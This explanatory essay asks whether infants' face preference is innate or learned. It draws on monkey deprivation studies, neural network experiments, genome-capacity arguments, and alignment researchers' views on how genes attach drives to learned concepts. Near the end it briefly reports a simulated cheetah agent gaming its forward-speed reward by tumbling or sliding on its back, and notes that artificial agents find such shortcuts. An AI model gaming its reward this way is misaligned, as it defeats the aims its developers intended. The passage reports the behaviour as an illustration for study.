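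To test the network on faces, the team kept its filters and trained new classifiers on their output. One sorted pictures into 205 categories, one of which was faces. Another identified 133 people. The team also repeated the experiment with ResNet-18. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Test | Trained without faces | Trained normally |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, classifying faces as faces | 86.5 | 93.9 |
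| AlexNet, identifying people | 69.3 | 65.9 |
| ResNet-18, classifying faces as faces | 92.9 | 96.0 |
| ResNet-18, identifying people | 65.3 | 59.8 |

Filters learned without faces were almost as useful for detecting faces as filters learned with them, and slightly more useful for telling people apart. The researchers suggest that training with faces makes a network's responses to different faces more alike, which helps it separate faces from objects but makes individuals harder to distinguish.

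As with the random network, the classifiers had learned from faces, the first from 70 labelled pictures and the second from 250 pictures of each person, or 33,250 in all. The experiment therefore shows that a learner with good general features can easily learn to recognise faces, but not that it can recognise them without having been trained on any.

The team also looked for a "face module" that did not depend on the classifiers. They averaged each fifth-layer filter's response over the whole image and looked for filters that responded more to faces than to any of the 204 other categories. They found two in the network trained without faces and four in the normal one. The two filters responded only 1.29 times as strongly to faces as to the next best category, compared with 3.63 times for the normal network's four. The two also responded about equally to upright and upside-down faces, whereas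 the normal network's filters responded more strongly to upright ones.

Two filters seem too few to call a module. The layer has 256 filters, and if each were equally likely to respond most to any of the 205 categories, one or two would favour faces by chance. Five more networks trained without faces had one or two such filters each. The differences from the normal network are more informative, but that network also trained on about twice as many images, so the lack of faces may not explain all of them.

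A network may need to learn from faces before it treats upright faces differently from upside-down ones. *Face processing emerges from object-trained convolutional neural networks* (2024) describes five types of network that were trained first on objects and then to tell faces from objects. After the second stage, the networks showed a face inversion effect, and 10 to 20% of the units in their final layer preferred faces.

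### Why deprived monkeys and deprived networks differ

Xu and colleagues think their result resembles the one from the face-deprived monkeys, whose responses to faces were weak and variable. But their network could classify and identify faces well, while the monkeys had no normal face patches and preferred to look at hands.

The tests were not equivalent. For each task, the network got a new classifier and at least 70 labelled faces before testing. The monkeys got no such training, and the researchers measured how their brains and eyes responded spontaneously. It would be fairer to train the monkeys to sort faces from objects and count how many examples they needed. Sugita's monkeys, which could apparently tell faces apart after months without seeing any, are a closer match to the network in this respect.

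The two experiments also measured different things in the brain and the network. Xu's team could examine every filter and found that fewer than 1% were face-selective. A brain scan would probably miss such a small minority. A standard convolutional network also has no equivalent of the cortical sheet, where similar neurons cluster, so it could not form a face patch even if it were trained only on faces.

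The network and the monkeys had also seen different things. The network learned to label photographs of 736 kinds of things. The monkeys saw little besides cages, toys and gloved hands, and features learned from such a limited range may transfer less well to faces. The monkeys also chose what to look at, whereas the network's training program determined what it saw, so the network could not develop a habit of looking at hands.

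Xu's team took their result as evidence against inborn face mechanisms because the network had none. But a network can show only that a mechanism is sufficient. If general features are enough for learning faces, babies don't need an inborn detector for that purpose, though they might still have one. The experiment also doesn't address the detector's proposed role, which is to make newborns look at faces in the first place.

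### Learning from three dots before birth

*Learning Innate Face Preferences* (Bednar and Miikkulainen, 2003) proposes that newborns prefer faces because the brain learns what a face looks like before birth, from patterns of activity that it generates itself. Its model of the visual system has about 408,000 units, arranged in sheets that represent the retina, the thalamus, the primary visual cortex and a higher visual area. The two cortical sheets are self-organising maps, in which neighbouring units learn to respond to similar inputs without any labels.

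1. Blurred discs appear at random positions, imitating the waves of spontaneous activity that cross the retina before birth. After 10,000 of these patterns, neurons in the primary visual cortex respond to edges at particular angles.
2. A generator in the brain stem produces triangles of three dark dots, placed like two eyes and a mouth and tilted only a few degrees from upright. Another 10,000 patterns, each with two triangles, train the higher area. Its neurons each cover about 45 degrees of the visual field, enough for a face at close range.
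3. For each pattern, the neurons that respond most strongly excite their neighbours and inhibit those further away. The active neurons then strengthen their connections to whatever was active below them.
4. At birth, the higher area responds to anything that resembles the three dots, including real faces, and the infant turns toward it.
5. The same neurons go on learning from the real faces that the infant sees.

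The rule for strengthening connections is Hebb's, with one addition:

new w = (w + α · x · y) / Σ (w + α · x · y)

Here w, x and y mean the same as in the rule for face patches, and α is the learning rate. Dividing by the sum over the receiving neuron's connections keeps their total strength constant.

After the prenatal stages, the model's preferences matched those of newborns in every comparison of schematic patterns where newborns had shown a reliable preference. The model also accounted for newborns' strong response to a checkerboard, which produced nearly three times as much activity in the model's primary visual cortex as any other pattern shown on a similar background. However, the researchers had some freedom in deriving a preference from the model's activity. They assumed that a response in the higher area would determine the preference unless activity in the primary visual cortex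 was much larger than usual, but they did not specify how much larger.

In one case the model preferred three upright dots without a head outline to the same dots upside down, but newborns one to six days old had shown no preference. Bednar and Miikkulainen suggest these babies had already learned to expect an outline, and predict that younger babies would prefer the upright dots.

The higher area also responded to 91% of 150 photographs of men's faces and to only 4.3% of 348 presentations of natural scenes. This is impressive for a system trained on dots, but the test was easy because the men posed against blank backgrounds at the one distance the model could handle, and the scenes differed from the portraits in lighting and background. The model also responded somewhere other than the centre of the face in 27% of the portraits.

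The exact shape of the training pattern mattered less for photographs than for schematic faces. In further simulations with nine shapes, including bars and top-heavy triangles, every shape of about the right size made the model respond more to faces than to other natural images. Three dots gave the best match to newborns' responses to schematic patterns. The model therefore predicts that newborns will prefer a symmetrical face-like pattern over one with both eyes pushed to one side, even though the two are equally top-heavy. Chicks that have never seen a face have neurons that tend to respond this way. The closest test in newborns, with 15 babies, found no reliable preference.

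### Innate knowledge that the brain learns

A preference that developed like this would be innate, because it would not come from experience of faces. It would also be learned, because the brain would learn it from its own activity, which genes would specify, through the same process by which the infant later learns the mother's face. Morton and Johnson's theory requires one system that directs the newborn's gaze and another that learns. In this model a single system does both, and early simulations suggested that its response to schematic faces declines as it learns real ones. That could explain why infants lose interest in such patterns at about a month, without one system taking over from another.

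The proposal still requires inborn information. Bednar and Miikkulainen acknowledge that a generator of three-dot patterns would need about as much genetic specification as Conspec. They argue that the generator is more flexible, because evolution could change the visual system without rewiring a detector to fit it. A simple generator could also train a cortex too complicated to specify connection by connection.

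There is good evidence that the developing brain produces its own activity and that this activity shapes vision. Before birth, for example, it helps separate the inputs from the two eyes into different layers of the thalamus. The model relies on PGO waves, a kind of activity that starts in the brain stem around the time of rapid-eye-movement sleep and travels to the thalamus and visual cortex. Fetuses spend much of their time in what looks like this kind of sleep. When researchers interrupted the waves in experiments, the environment had more influence on development.

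But in 2003 researchers had measured only the timing of the activity that PGO waves produce in the visual system, not its spatial shape. The three dots are an assumption, chosen because they fit the newborn data. Researchers also disagreed about how closely PGO waves in newborns resemble those in adults.

Touch is another possible source. In *Modeling the Minimal Newborn's Intersubjective Mind*, Pitti, Kuniyoshi and colleagues (2013) simulated a fetus whose moving mouth and eyelids stretch the skin of its face. In the model's superior colliculus, one layer maps the facial skin and another maps the visual field. A third layer links the two maps and becomes sensitive to the arrangement of eyes and mouth. On this account, the fetus's own face provides the template, so the genes need not specify three dots. But the genes would still have to align the two maps, so that the image of another person's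 face falls on the part of the linking layer that represents the infant's own.

Both models produce sensitivity to face-like patterns, but from different sources and in different parts of the brain. Matching newborns' behaviour therefore cannot show which, if either, is right. Measuring the activity itself would be more informative. If imaging showed that PGO waves had no consistent shape, Bednar and Miikkulainen's model would be wrong, even if it fitted the looking times well.

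### Face selectivity from general training

Several recent experiments have tested whether ordinary photographs that include some faces are enough for a network to learn about faces. Prince and colleagues trained AlexNet on ImageNet without labels. The training pushed the network to produce similar outputs for two distorted versions of each photograph, while keeping its output features from duplicating one another. Separate groups of units became selective for faces, bodies, scenes and written words, and kept their selectivity on new pictures.

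Switching off the face-selective units made the network worse at recognising some kinds of pictures, and switching off the scene-selective units made it worse at others. The two patterns of impairment were slightly negatively correlated (−0.21).

They also found much stronger selectivity in trained networks than in random ones, including one trained on ImageNet's usual labels. Baek's team, however, had found that the usual training made face units less selective. The two teams examined different layers and used different tests, and *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (2020) warns that such choices may explain why researchers reach different conclusions about selective units.

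Janini and Cichy compared eight networks trained without labels to the brains of 32 people. About 3.6% of the units in each network's final stage were face-selective. Across 40 kinds of pictures, the average response of these units correlated at 0.73 with that of the fusiform face area, and at 0.59 when faces were left out. Like the fusiform area, the units responded more strongly to round objects than to angular ones, and also responded to animal faces and to objects that look like faces.

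The networks matched the fusiform area less well on simplified faces. Cartoon faces produced reliably stronger responses than objects in only one of the eight networks, and weaker ones in four. The fusiform area responded strongly to cartoons, and newborns turn toward even simpler patterns. General training on photographs therefore explains the adult face area better than it explains the newborn's preference. Janini and Cichy claim only that such learning is enough to produce many properties of face-selective cortex, and leave open whether the brain learns this way.

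Recordings from monkeys support the idea that face neurons belong to a more general system. In *The neural code for “face cells” is not face-specific*, Vinken, Prince and colleagues found that a neuron's responses to hundreds of objects predicted how strongly it preferred faces. Prince and colleagues add that networks trained on ImageNet predicted these neurons' responses better than networks trained only on faces.

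Recognising individuals may take more specialised training. Prince and colleagues cite work by Katharina Dobs's team in which networks trained only to categorise objects were poor at identifying people. *A tale of two lexica* describes a comparison by the same team in which a face-trained network and an object-trained network each did worse at the other's task. Xu's network scored 69% among 133 people, but this is high only compared with another object-trained network, so it is weak evidence against the need for specialised training. Training on both kinds of task may be needed to imitate some human responses. Gupta and Dobs (2025), in *Human-like face pareidolia emerges in deep neural networks*, conclude that this combination explains why people see faces in clouds and electrical sockets.

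The timing of monkeys' neural responses also suggests that detecting and recognising faces work differently. In *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex*, Shi, Bi and colleagues (2026) recorded from neurons in face patches while monkeys looked at 1,525 faces and 1,392 objects. They used AlexNet to describe each picture as a set of features, then worked out which features each neuron responded to.

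For about the first 100 milliseconds, the neurons responded to the same features in faces as in objects, the ones that distinguish faces from other things. The pattern then changed within 20 milliseconds, but only for faces. In one patch, 62% of the neurons reversed their preferences for the main features, and neurons began to respond to finer details that distinguish one face from another. AlexNet's units, which process each picture in a single pass, showed no such difference between faces and objects.

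A network with general training is therefore a reasonable model of the first stage, in which the neurons detect a face, but not of the second. The monkeys had normal face patches, so the recordings cannot show whether either stage would develop in an animal that had never seen a face.

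## Built-in priors and learned representations in artificial systems

Even a network that has never seen a face has a good deal built in. Its designers decide how its layers connect, what weights it starts with, what it has to learn and which images it sees, and each of these decisions acts as a prior.

Every learner needs a built-in prior. In *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, Zador (2019) gives the example of a program that has to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8. If it can fit only straight lines, it predicts 10. If it can fit polynomials of degree four, it has five numbers to adjust and only four points to match, so it can fit the points perfectly and still predict 42 or any other number. The no-free-lunch theorem shows more generally that every learning method does badly on some kind of data.

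### Five places for a prior

The table lists the main places where designers can put a prior, with the closest candidate in the infant for each.

| Place | Example in an artificial system | Candidate in the infant |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | The same filter runs across the whole image | The retinotopic proto-map, and early connections between future face areas |
| Initial weights | Weights copied from a network trained on another task | A template such as Conspec, or a preference learned before birth from the brain's own activity |
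| Objective | Naming the object, or giving similar outputs for two distorted copies of a photograph | Unknown; perhaps predicting what comes next |
| Order and selection of data | Blur-first training, or a collection without faces | Poor eyesight, caregivers who lean in close, and the newborn's own turns toward faces |
| Reward | Points in a video game | Food, comfort and responses from people |

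Conspec belongs in two of these rows because its wiring would be like a set of initial weights, but it would affect the cortex by changing the data the cortex receives. An engineer could copy it by leaving the main network without built-in information about faces and adding a small, fixed program that points the camera at them. Experiments on face-selective units cannot test this arrangement because the networks have no control over their input.

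### How much a genome can specify

One argument for learning relies on counting bits. A human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons and at least 10¹⁴ synapses. Naming the target of one connection means picking one neuron out of 10¹¹, which takes log₂(10¹¹), or about 37 bits. Listing every connection would therefore take

10¹⁴ × 37 = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits

The human genome has about 3 billion nucleotides. Each is one of four kinds and carries at most 2 bits, so the genome can hold at most about 6 × 10⁹ bits. The list of connections is about 600,000 times too long to fit, which Zador rounds up to six orders of magnitude. Small animals don't have this problem. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024) reports that the worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, so a complete table of which connects to which needs only about 90,000 bits, and its genome can hold about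 200 million.

The human genome must therefore contain rules for growing a brain instead of a wiring list. This rules out an inborn copy of an adult's face areas, connection by connection, but not an inborn face detector. A template for three blobs needs a horizontal position, a vertical position and a size for each blob. If each of these nine numbers has 32 possible values, the template takes 9 × 5 = 45 bits, plus a few more for the contrast and the threshold for responding. Even the wasteful method of specifying each of 1,000 connections to a detector neuron separately would take only 37,000 bits, or 0.0006% of the genome's capacity.

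A detector for a pattern that takes 45 bits to write down could still be hard to grow, because genes guide growing nerve fibres through chemical signals. The chicks with neurons tuned to a face-like pattern are better evidence on this point than any calculation.

The number of bits needed to specify an innate prior is also a poor measure of its importance. Nearly all of the information in an adult's neural connections must come from outside the genome, but a 45-bit template that determines what an infant looks at in its first weeks could influence a great many of those connections.

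### Zador's case for innate structure

Zador, a neuroscientist, accepts the capacity calculation but thinks many AI researchers are wrong to conclude from it that animals learn quickly because they have a better learning algorithm, probably one that needs no labels. He argues that most animal behaviour does not come from clever learning. A colt walks within hours of birth, and spiders hatch ready to hunt. Related species of deer mice dig burrows of different shapes, and pups raised by foster mothers of the other species still dig like their biological parents.

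Evolution should favour such abilities when they matter early. Shuvaev and colleagues, whose team includes Zador, use a simple model in which an animal's chance of still being alive changes at each step according to

p(t + 1) = p(t) · [1 − α(1 − c(t))]

where c is the share of occasions on which the animal gets a task right and α is how much mistakes endanger it. Suppose that α is 0.1. An animal that is right 94% of the time has a 94% chance of surviving ten steps, while one that is right 10% of the time has a 39% chance. The model suits chicks and tortoises better than babies. Parents protect a human infant from most of its mistakes, and Shuvaev and colleagues acknowledge that the model does not explain why mammals are helpless for so long.

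Zador also gives learning a role. Young rats form "place cells", neurons that fire when the animal is in a particular location, the first time they explore outside the nest, but which cell stands for which place depends on where they go. He calls the inborn part scaffolding, and he thinks people are likewise born with circuitry for faces and learn particular faces.

His evidence about faces is weaker than his evidence about burrows. He relies partly on the claim that monkeys raised without faces prefer them at first sight, which matches Sugita's result. Two years earlier, Arcaro and colleagues had disputed Sugita's statistics and reported that their own face-deprived monkeys looked at hands. *Complex computation from developmental priors*, which also models how genes might wire a network, lists recognising face-like objects in the womb among the tasks that seem hard-coded, but the experiment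 on fetuses is too uncertain to support that. The general argument for innate structure holds without the evidence about faces, but readers from machine learning could easily conclude that the question about faces is settled.

### Squeezing a network through a small genome

Shuvaev and colleagues tested whether a short set of rules can produce a network that works before it has any training of its own. A "p-network" performs the task, and a much smaller "g-network" represents the genome. Each neuron in the p-network has a binary label, loosely like a set of chemical markers. The g-network takes the labels of two neurons and outputs the strength of the connection between them.

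1. The p-network starts with random weights and trains briefly on the task.
2. The g-network trains to reproduce the p-network's weights from the neurons' labels. It is too small to memorise them, so it has to find regularities.
3. The g-network generates a complete new set of weights, and the p-network starts again from these.
4. The cycle repeats, 500 times in the first experiment, until the p-network does well as soon as the g-network has generated it.

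The goal is to minimise

J = E₀(G) + γ · H(G)

where E₀ is the p-network's error before any training of its own, H is the size of the genome G, and γ sets how much size matters. In practice the researchers fixed the size and minimised the error.

| Task | Compression | Before training | Random start | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 322-fold | 94% | 10% | 98% |
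| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 1,038-fold | 79% | 10% | 98% |
| Small photographs in ten categories (CIFAR-10) | 92-fold | 76% | 10% | 89% |

For the digits, 1,973 numbers in the g-network replaced 636,010 in the p-network. The method also worked on two video games, and in one of them the network kept almost all of its performance at about 3,500-fold compression.

These results make an inborn detector more plausible, since a small genome can evidently encode a useful visual skill. But that skill still came from data, because the p-networks learned from labelled images in every cycle and the g-network passed on what they had learned. Shuvaev and colleagues point out that real evolution cannot copy learned connections into the genes like this. They used the shortcut because natural selection is slow, and they argue that the overall effect is similar.

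The compressed CIFAR-10 networks began with a higher score than networks with random initial weights but then improved along the same curve, so their head start did not make them learn faster. If this held for infants, a newborn's preference for faces would not mean that its cortex learns faces any faster. However, a preference that turns the infant's head also gives it more faces to learn from, whereas these networks could not choose which images they were trained on.

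Inheritance did not always help the networks learn new tasks. A start inherited from digits slightly slowed the learning of clothing categories. When the researchers moved from CIFAR-10 to photographs of house numbers, inheriting only the first layer helped. The network reached 50% accuracy after about 3.2 passes through the data, compared with 4.8 when they copied that layer uncompressed. Inheriting only the last two layers made learning slower than a random start. Early layers respond to general features such as edges, while late layers respond to the particular categories. An inherited prior is therefore safer when it is general or concerns something that every generation will encounter. Every generation encounters faces, so this result doesn't count against an inborn face template.

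### What people still design in machine face detection

The choices engineers have made in building face detectors show how much a system needs before it sees data. *Rapid Object Detection using a Boosted Cascade of Simple Features* (Paul Viola and Michael Jones, 2001) describes the best-known early success. People designed the detector's features, and a program learned which ones to use.

Each feature compares neighbouring rectangles in a small window of the image:

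f = (sum of brightness in one set of rectangles) − (sum in the other)

A window of 24 by 24 pixels allows over 180,000 such features. Using 4,916 labelled faces and many non-faces, the program picked the feature that best separated the two, gave more weight to the examples it had misclassified, and repeated the process. The first feature it picked measures whether the eye region is darker than the upper cheeks, and the second measures whether the eyes are darker than the bridge of the nose.

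The Viola-Jones detector applies its features in stages and discards an image region as soon as one stage rejects it. Viola and Jones reported that two features could keep essentially all of the faces while letting through about 40% of the non-faces. That is too many errors for a final decision, but it works well for a first filter because later stages have far fewer regions to examine. A newborn's bias toward face-like patterns could be useful in the same way. It doesn't have to exclude window frames and electrical sockets if the cortex can later learn to distinguish them from faces.

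The finished detector used 6,061 features. Choosing each one from 180,000 candidates takes about 17.5 bits, and another 32 bits would be ample for its threshold and weight. The whole detector therefore fits in roughly 300,000 bits, or 0.005% of the human genome's capacity, so a frontal face detector good enough for practical use is small enough to inherit. Development might still be unable to build one, and newborns show no sign of having a detector that good, since they seem to accept many top-heavy patterns as readily as faces.

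Later detectors replaced the rectangles with convolutional networks, which learn the features as well as their weights. This removed the most obvious piece of human design, but people still choose the network's layout and how it searches for faces of different sizes. They decide whether a cartoon, a masked face or the back of a head counts as a face, and they label the training images accordingly. They also decide how heavily to penalize a missed face relative to a false detection. Infants get no such labels, and it is unclear what would correspond to those penalties.

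By 2026, automatic detection had become routine in research on infants. *Baby Geniuses* (Oppenheimer, 2026) describes a laboratory in Texas where AI tools detect and identify the objects in every scene the cameras record. Results still depend on the view. For example, Nikolov and D'Souza's program missed faces in head-camera video.

### A motion cue that teaches a system about hands

An inborn cue doesn't have to resemble what the learner ends up knowing about. *From simple innate biases to complex visual concepts* (Ullman, Harari and Dorfman, 2012) describes a system that learned to find hands, starting from a rule about movement. Hands are hard to find because they constantly change shape and seldom stand out. When the researchers tried general methods for picking out eye-catching regions or likely objects, fewer than 2% of the selected regions were hands.

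Their rule detects "mover" events, in which something moves up to a stationary thing and makes it move or change. The program divides each video frame into cells of 30 by 30 pixels. It reports an event when motion enters a cell, stays briefly and leaves, and the cell looks different afterwards. This requires no concept of an object. In about 65 minutes of video of people handling things, 65% of the regions the program picked out contained hands.

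A standard learning program then used these regions as examples. At first, 97% of the regions it called hands were hands, but it found only 2% of the hands in the video, mostly ones gripping objects. Two additions improved detection. The system tracked each detected hand for up to two seconds, which gave it pictures of the same hand in other shapes. It also learned where hands lie in relation to the face, shoulders and arms, so it could find an unfamiliar-looking hand at the end of an arm. After three rounds, it did nearly as well as a system trained on hand-labelled images.

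The system used the same events to learn to tell where a person is looking. People usually look at an object as they reach for it, so the system took a picture of the face at the start of each event and labelled it with the direction of the hand. To estimate the gaze direction of a new face, it found the ten most similar pictures and averaged their directions. Its accuracy on people it had not seen before approached that of two human observers.

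For this step, however, Ullman and colleagues used a ready-made face detector and a hand-designed description of the face based on the directions of its edges. They justified the detector by pointing out that infants detect faces before they follow gaze. The model therefore shows what face detection makes possible, but doesn't settle where face detection comes from.

An inborn interest in things that move other objects may help explain the results from monkeys raised by masked keepers. Gloved hands moved most of the objects these monkeys saw, so this interest would have drawn them to hands even without the food. Ullman and colleagues suggest a test: if young monkeys repeatedly saw an artificial device moving objects, brain regions for hands might come to respond to the device. A similar experiment could pair faces or hands with movement but no reward, to separate two influences that were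 combined in the masked-keeper study.

### Helplessness as pretraining

Ullman's system learned from a signal specific to one kind of thing. In *Helpless infants are learning a foundation model*, Cusack, Ranzato and Charvet (2024) propose instead that infants first learn about everything at once. They compare early infancy to the first stage of training a large AI model. A foundation model is a network that learns general patterns from a huge amount of mostly unlabelled data, and developers can then adapt it to many tasks with little further training.

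Trinity College Dublin's *Babies use ‘helpless’ infant period to learn powerful foundation models* reports a comparison of the timing of brain development across species, which found that human brains are not especially immature at birth compared with those of animals that become independent sooner. This contradicts the usual explanation for human helplessness, that babies have big heads and must be born early, with immature brains. The researchers suggest that the helpless period is useful because it gives infants time to learn general representations that make later learning more efficient.

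The visual cortex of two-month-olds fits this idea quite well, since its responses resemble those of networks trained without labels, but newborns' looking behaviour fits it less well. Zettersten, Foushee and Goddu (2025), in *‘Helpless’ infants are active, goal-directed agents*, object to the claim that early representations are "not yet connected to outputs". They point out that newborns already learn how their actions change what happens to them, and that within months infants vocalise to get a response from adults. If a long passive stage were useful, infants who move early should do worse later, but early walkers tend to talk earlier.

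The evidence about faces favours Zettersten and colleagues on this point. A baby that turns to follow a face-like pattern in its first hour is already influencing the data it learns from, which a network in pretraining cannot do. But the two views disagree mainly about whether passive learning forms a separate stage. An infant could learn general features from whatever it sees while a few simple biases affect what it sees.

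Older children choose their data more deliberately. Oppenheimer describes an experiment by the psychologist Chen Yu and his colleagues in which parents and toddlers looked at a picture book together. Children learned the words more efficiently when they did the pointing themselves than when they followed their parents' lead.

### How much data infants and networks need

Cusack says that foundation models "require vastly more data than babies" (Medical Xpress, 2024). Oppenheimer gives a current estimate that large language models train on 10,000 to 100,000 times more language than a child ever hears.

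Whether infants see fewer images than vision models are trained on depends on how the images are counted. Based on head-camera recordings, an infant is estimated to have been awake for about 800 hours by three months, with faces in view for 210 of them. At one image per second, that is about 2.9 million images, of which about 760,000 contain faces. The images with faces alone outnumber the 662,619 face-free photographs that Xu's team used to train AlexNet.

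An infant's images are much less varied, though. Most of the faces belong to a few people, and one second usually looks much like the next. Infants also have very few labels. Zador cites a system for answering questions about pictures that trained on more than 10 million labelled examples. A child who asked a question every second, day and night, would need almost four months to get that many. It may be better to compare how quickly infants and machines learn something new once they have some experience. The one-month-olds in de Haan's pilot test remembered a stranger's photograph after seeing it for a total of 52 seconds, but they had already been looking at faces for weeks.

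An artificial network trained from random weights has to learn both what evolution has built into an infant and what the infant learns from experience, which is why Zador suggests that "supervised evolution" would be as good a name for this training as "supervised learning". Infants therefore need little data partly because of what natural selection has already built in. The genome limits how much information they can inherit, but a few well-chosen bits about where to look could greatly reduce the data needed.

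### Attaching inborn drives to learned concepts

AI alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend. Some study the brain because a similar problem seems to have arisen in evolution. A child's genes are fixed before the child learns anything, yet people reliably come to care about things they have to learn about, such as friends and reputation.

Turner (2022) argues in *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* that genes have very little access to learned concepts. He starts with an AI that learns what a tree is. Before training, nobody can say which parts of the network will represent trees, so nobody can write a program that reads those parts and rewards the AI for valuing trees. Genes would have the same difficulty with a concept such as death, because they would have to specify a connection to neurons whose meaning depends on what the person learns.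 Sensory signals are different because the cells of the retina are in predictable places, so Turner has no objection to an inborn "cute-face-detector" wired to them that triggers a reward. He concludes that most human values must grow out of simple inborn circuits combined with learning.

Turner argues that an inborn connection could not rely on a concept always forming in the same part of the brain, because people born blind develop very different functional areas. This argument is weaker for faces than he supposes, since face areas form in fairly consistent places even in people born blind, as do symbol areas in trained monkeys. Genes could perhaps specify a connection to that general location. The connection would be unreliable, though, because no normal face patch formed there in monkeys raised without faces, and a patch's location gives a growing nerve fibre no information about what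 any single neuron in it represents.

Jacob Cannell, replying to Turner's post, thinks that evolution solved the problem through what he calls proxy matching. Early in life, a crude inborn circuit responds to roughly the right things. The brain finds the learned representation that is active at the same times and connects it to the inborn response, and the learned representation gradually takes over from the circuit. His main example is imprinting, in which a chick's inborn circuit responds to large, nearby moving things. These are usually its parents, but a person or a glider can also trigger it. He also mentions infants' primitive face detectors. In *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, Cannell describes a learner as a prior, an initial set of goals and a learning algorithm, and expects the prior to be tiny compared with what the learner ends up knowing.

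Turner doubted that this shows genes can reliably locate learned concepts. Cannell answered that proxy matching is reasonably reliable only when the early environment is normal enough. When another commenter also argued for rough proxies, Turner objected that imprinting relies on things the animal can sense directly, and asked what crude signal could reliably identify the thought that someone is cheating. Another reply to the post suggested that learned concepts could become tied to signals from inside the body, such as hunger, by predicting them, and noted that these signals were in use long before mammals had a cortex.

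Steve Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, gives the most detailed account of how the connection could form. According to Asterisk's *The sweet lesson of neuroscience*, he divides the brain into a learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, and a mostly fixed steering subsystem in the hypothalamus and brainstem, which supplies reflexes and rewards. The steering subsystem's superior colliculus can respond to simple cues for faces, motion and threats before the cortex has learned what a face is. Circuits that Byrnes calls Thought Assessors then learn to predict what the steering subsystem is about to do.

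Applied to faces, the simplest version of such a predictor would work like this. Let s be 1 when the inborn detector responds and 0 when it doesn't, and let aᵢ be the activity of each learned neuron that feeds the predictor. The prediction and the change in each connection are

ŝ = Σ wᵢ · aᵢ  and  Δwᵢ = η · (s − ŝ) · aᵢ

Connections grow stronger if they come from neurons that help to predict the detector's output, and the others weaken. Suppose that the detector responds to 90% of faces and to 20% of other things, more or less at random. If a predictor receives input from a learned representation of faces, its output will settle near 0.9 when a face is present and near 0.2 when it isn't. Any threshold between these values separates the two cases, so the predictor becomes more accurate than the detector that trained it. But this works only if the detector's mistakes are random. If it responds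 to every clock, and clocks are common, the predictor will learn to respond to clocks too.

### Evidence from infants and animals

All three researchers accept that there is a crude inborn face detector, and tests of newborns in their first hour and of chicks raised without faces both support this. The infant evidence is consistent with Turner's view that the detailed category is probably learned. It is not evidence about concepts such as death or cheating, which have no simple visual sign.

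Under Cannell's proposal, an early, crude response to faces should give way to a learned one. Infants' preferences roughly follow this pattern, which Morton and Johnson had already proposed. But the pattern does not show that the early detector selects which learned representation gets connected to reward, which is the new part of Cannell's idea. People born blind develop responses to faces in the usual brain region without a visual proxy, so touch, sound or existing connections must also be able to guide that development.

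Byrnes's split fits the signs that the superior colliculus is involved in newborns' preference for face-like patterns. Asterisk adds that a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's cell types is in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, which is expected if evolution put many specialised circuits there. The weak point is again that neurons recorded in the monkey superior colliculus responded equally to upright and inverted face-like patterns. Such neurons could signal roughly that something face-like is present, but they could not teach the cortex which way up a face goes.

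The cortex may also start out less blank than the untrained network Asterisk compares it to. Newborn monkeys already have orderly visual maps. Bednar and Miikkulainen propose that inborn and learned preferences can share the same visual areas if the brain trains the cortex before birth on activity it generates itself. Most visual ability would still be learned, as Byrnes thinks, but the inborn part would no longer need a separate visual system.

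### Where the analogy with AI values fails

A preference for three blobs is much closer to face detection than face detection is to having values. A newborn can look longer at a face without caring about the person, and a toddler can find a face quickly without being kind. An inborn bias toward faces might help infants associate faces with social rewards, but none of the infant experiments tested this.

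Some researchers doubt that values depend on learning as heavily as Turner and Byrnes suggest. *The heritability of human values* raises an objection from behaviour genetics, the study of how far genes explain differences between people. One reply's estimate is that describing the brain's inborn rewards would take thousands of lines of code, while describing everything an adult wants would take millions or billions. The objection and the reply could both be right, because a small genetic difference in the rewards could lead to large differences in what people come to want. The reply's numbers are guesses, but for faces at least, researchers can measure the inborn part directly.

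Crude signals are also riskier in a system that searches hard for ways to obtain a reward. Newborns don't create face-like patterns to trigger their own face detectors, but artificial agents do find comparable shortcuts. When Shuvaev and colleagues rewarded a simulated cheetah for moving forward quickly, it often learned to tumble on its head or slide along on its back. Agents that began with weights from a compressed genome ran normally, but this was one simulated task, and the genome had come from repeated training on that task.

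Evolution could discard countless failures over millions of years, whereas Turner points out that people will get few attempts with a very capable AI. But genes must specify everything before learning begins, while developers can stop training, examine what a network has learned, and then add a reward or a safeguard. If their tools for locating a concept inside the network are good enough, they do not have to rely on a crude cue such as three blobs arranged like a face.

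Today's language models also differ from infants in when rewards begin to shape them. Developers first train the models to predict a vast amount of text, and use rewards to shape their behaviour later, when the models already have many human concepts. Rewards shape an infant from birth, while its concepts are still forming. Asterisk concedes that if such models can become generally intelligent without brain-like learning, Byrnes's account will have little to offer AI safety.
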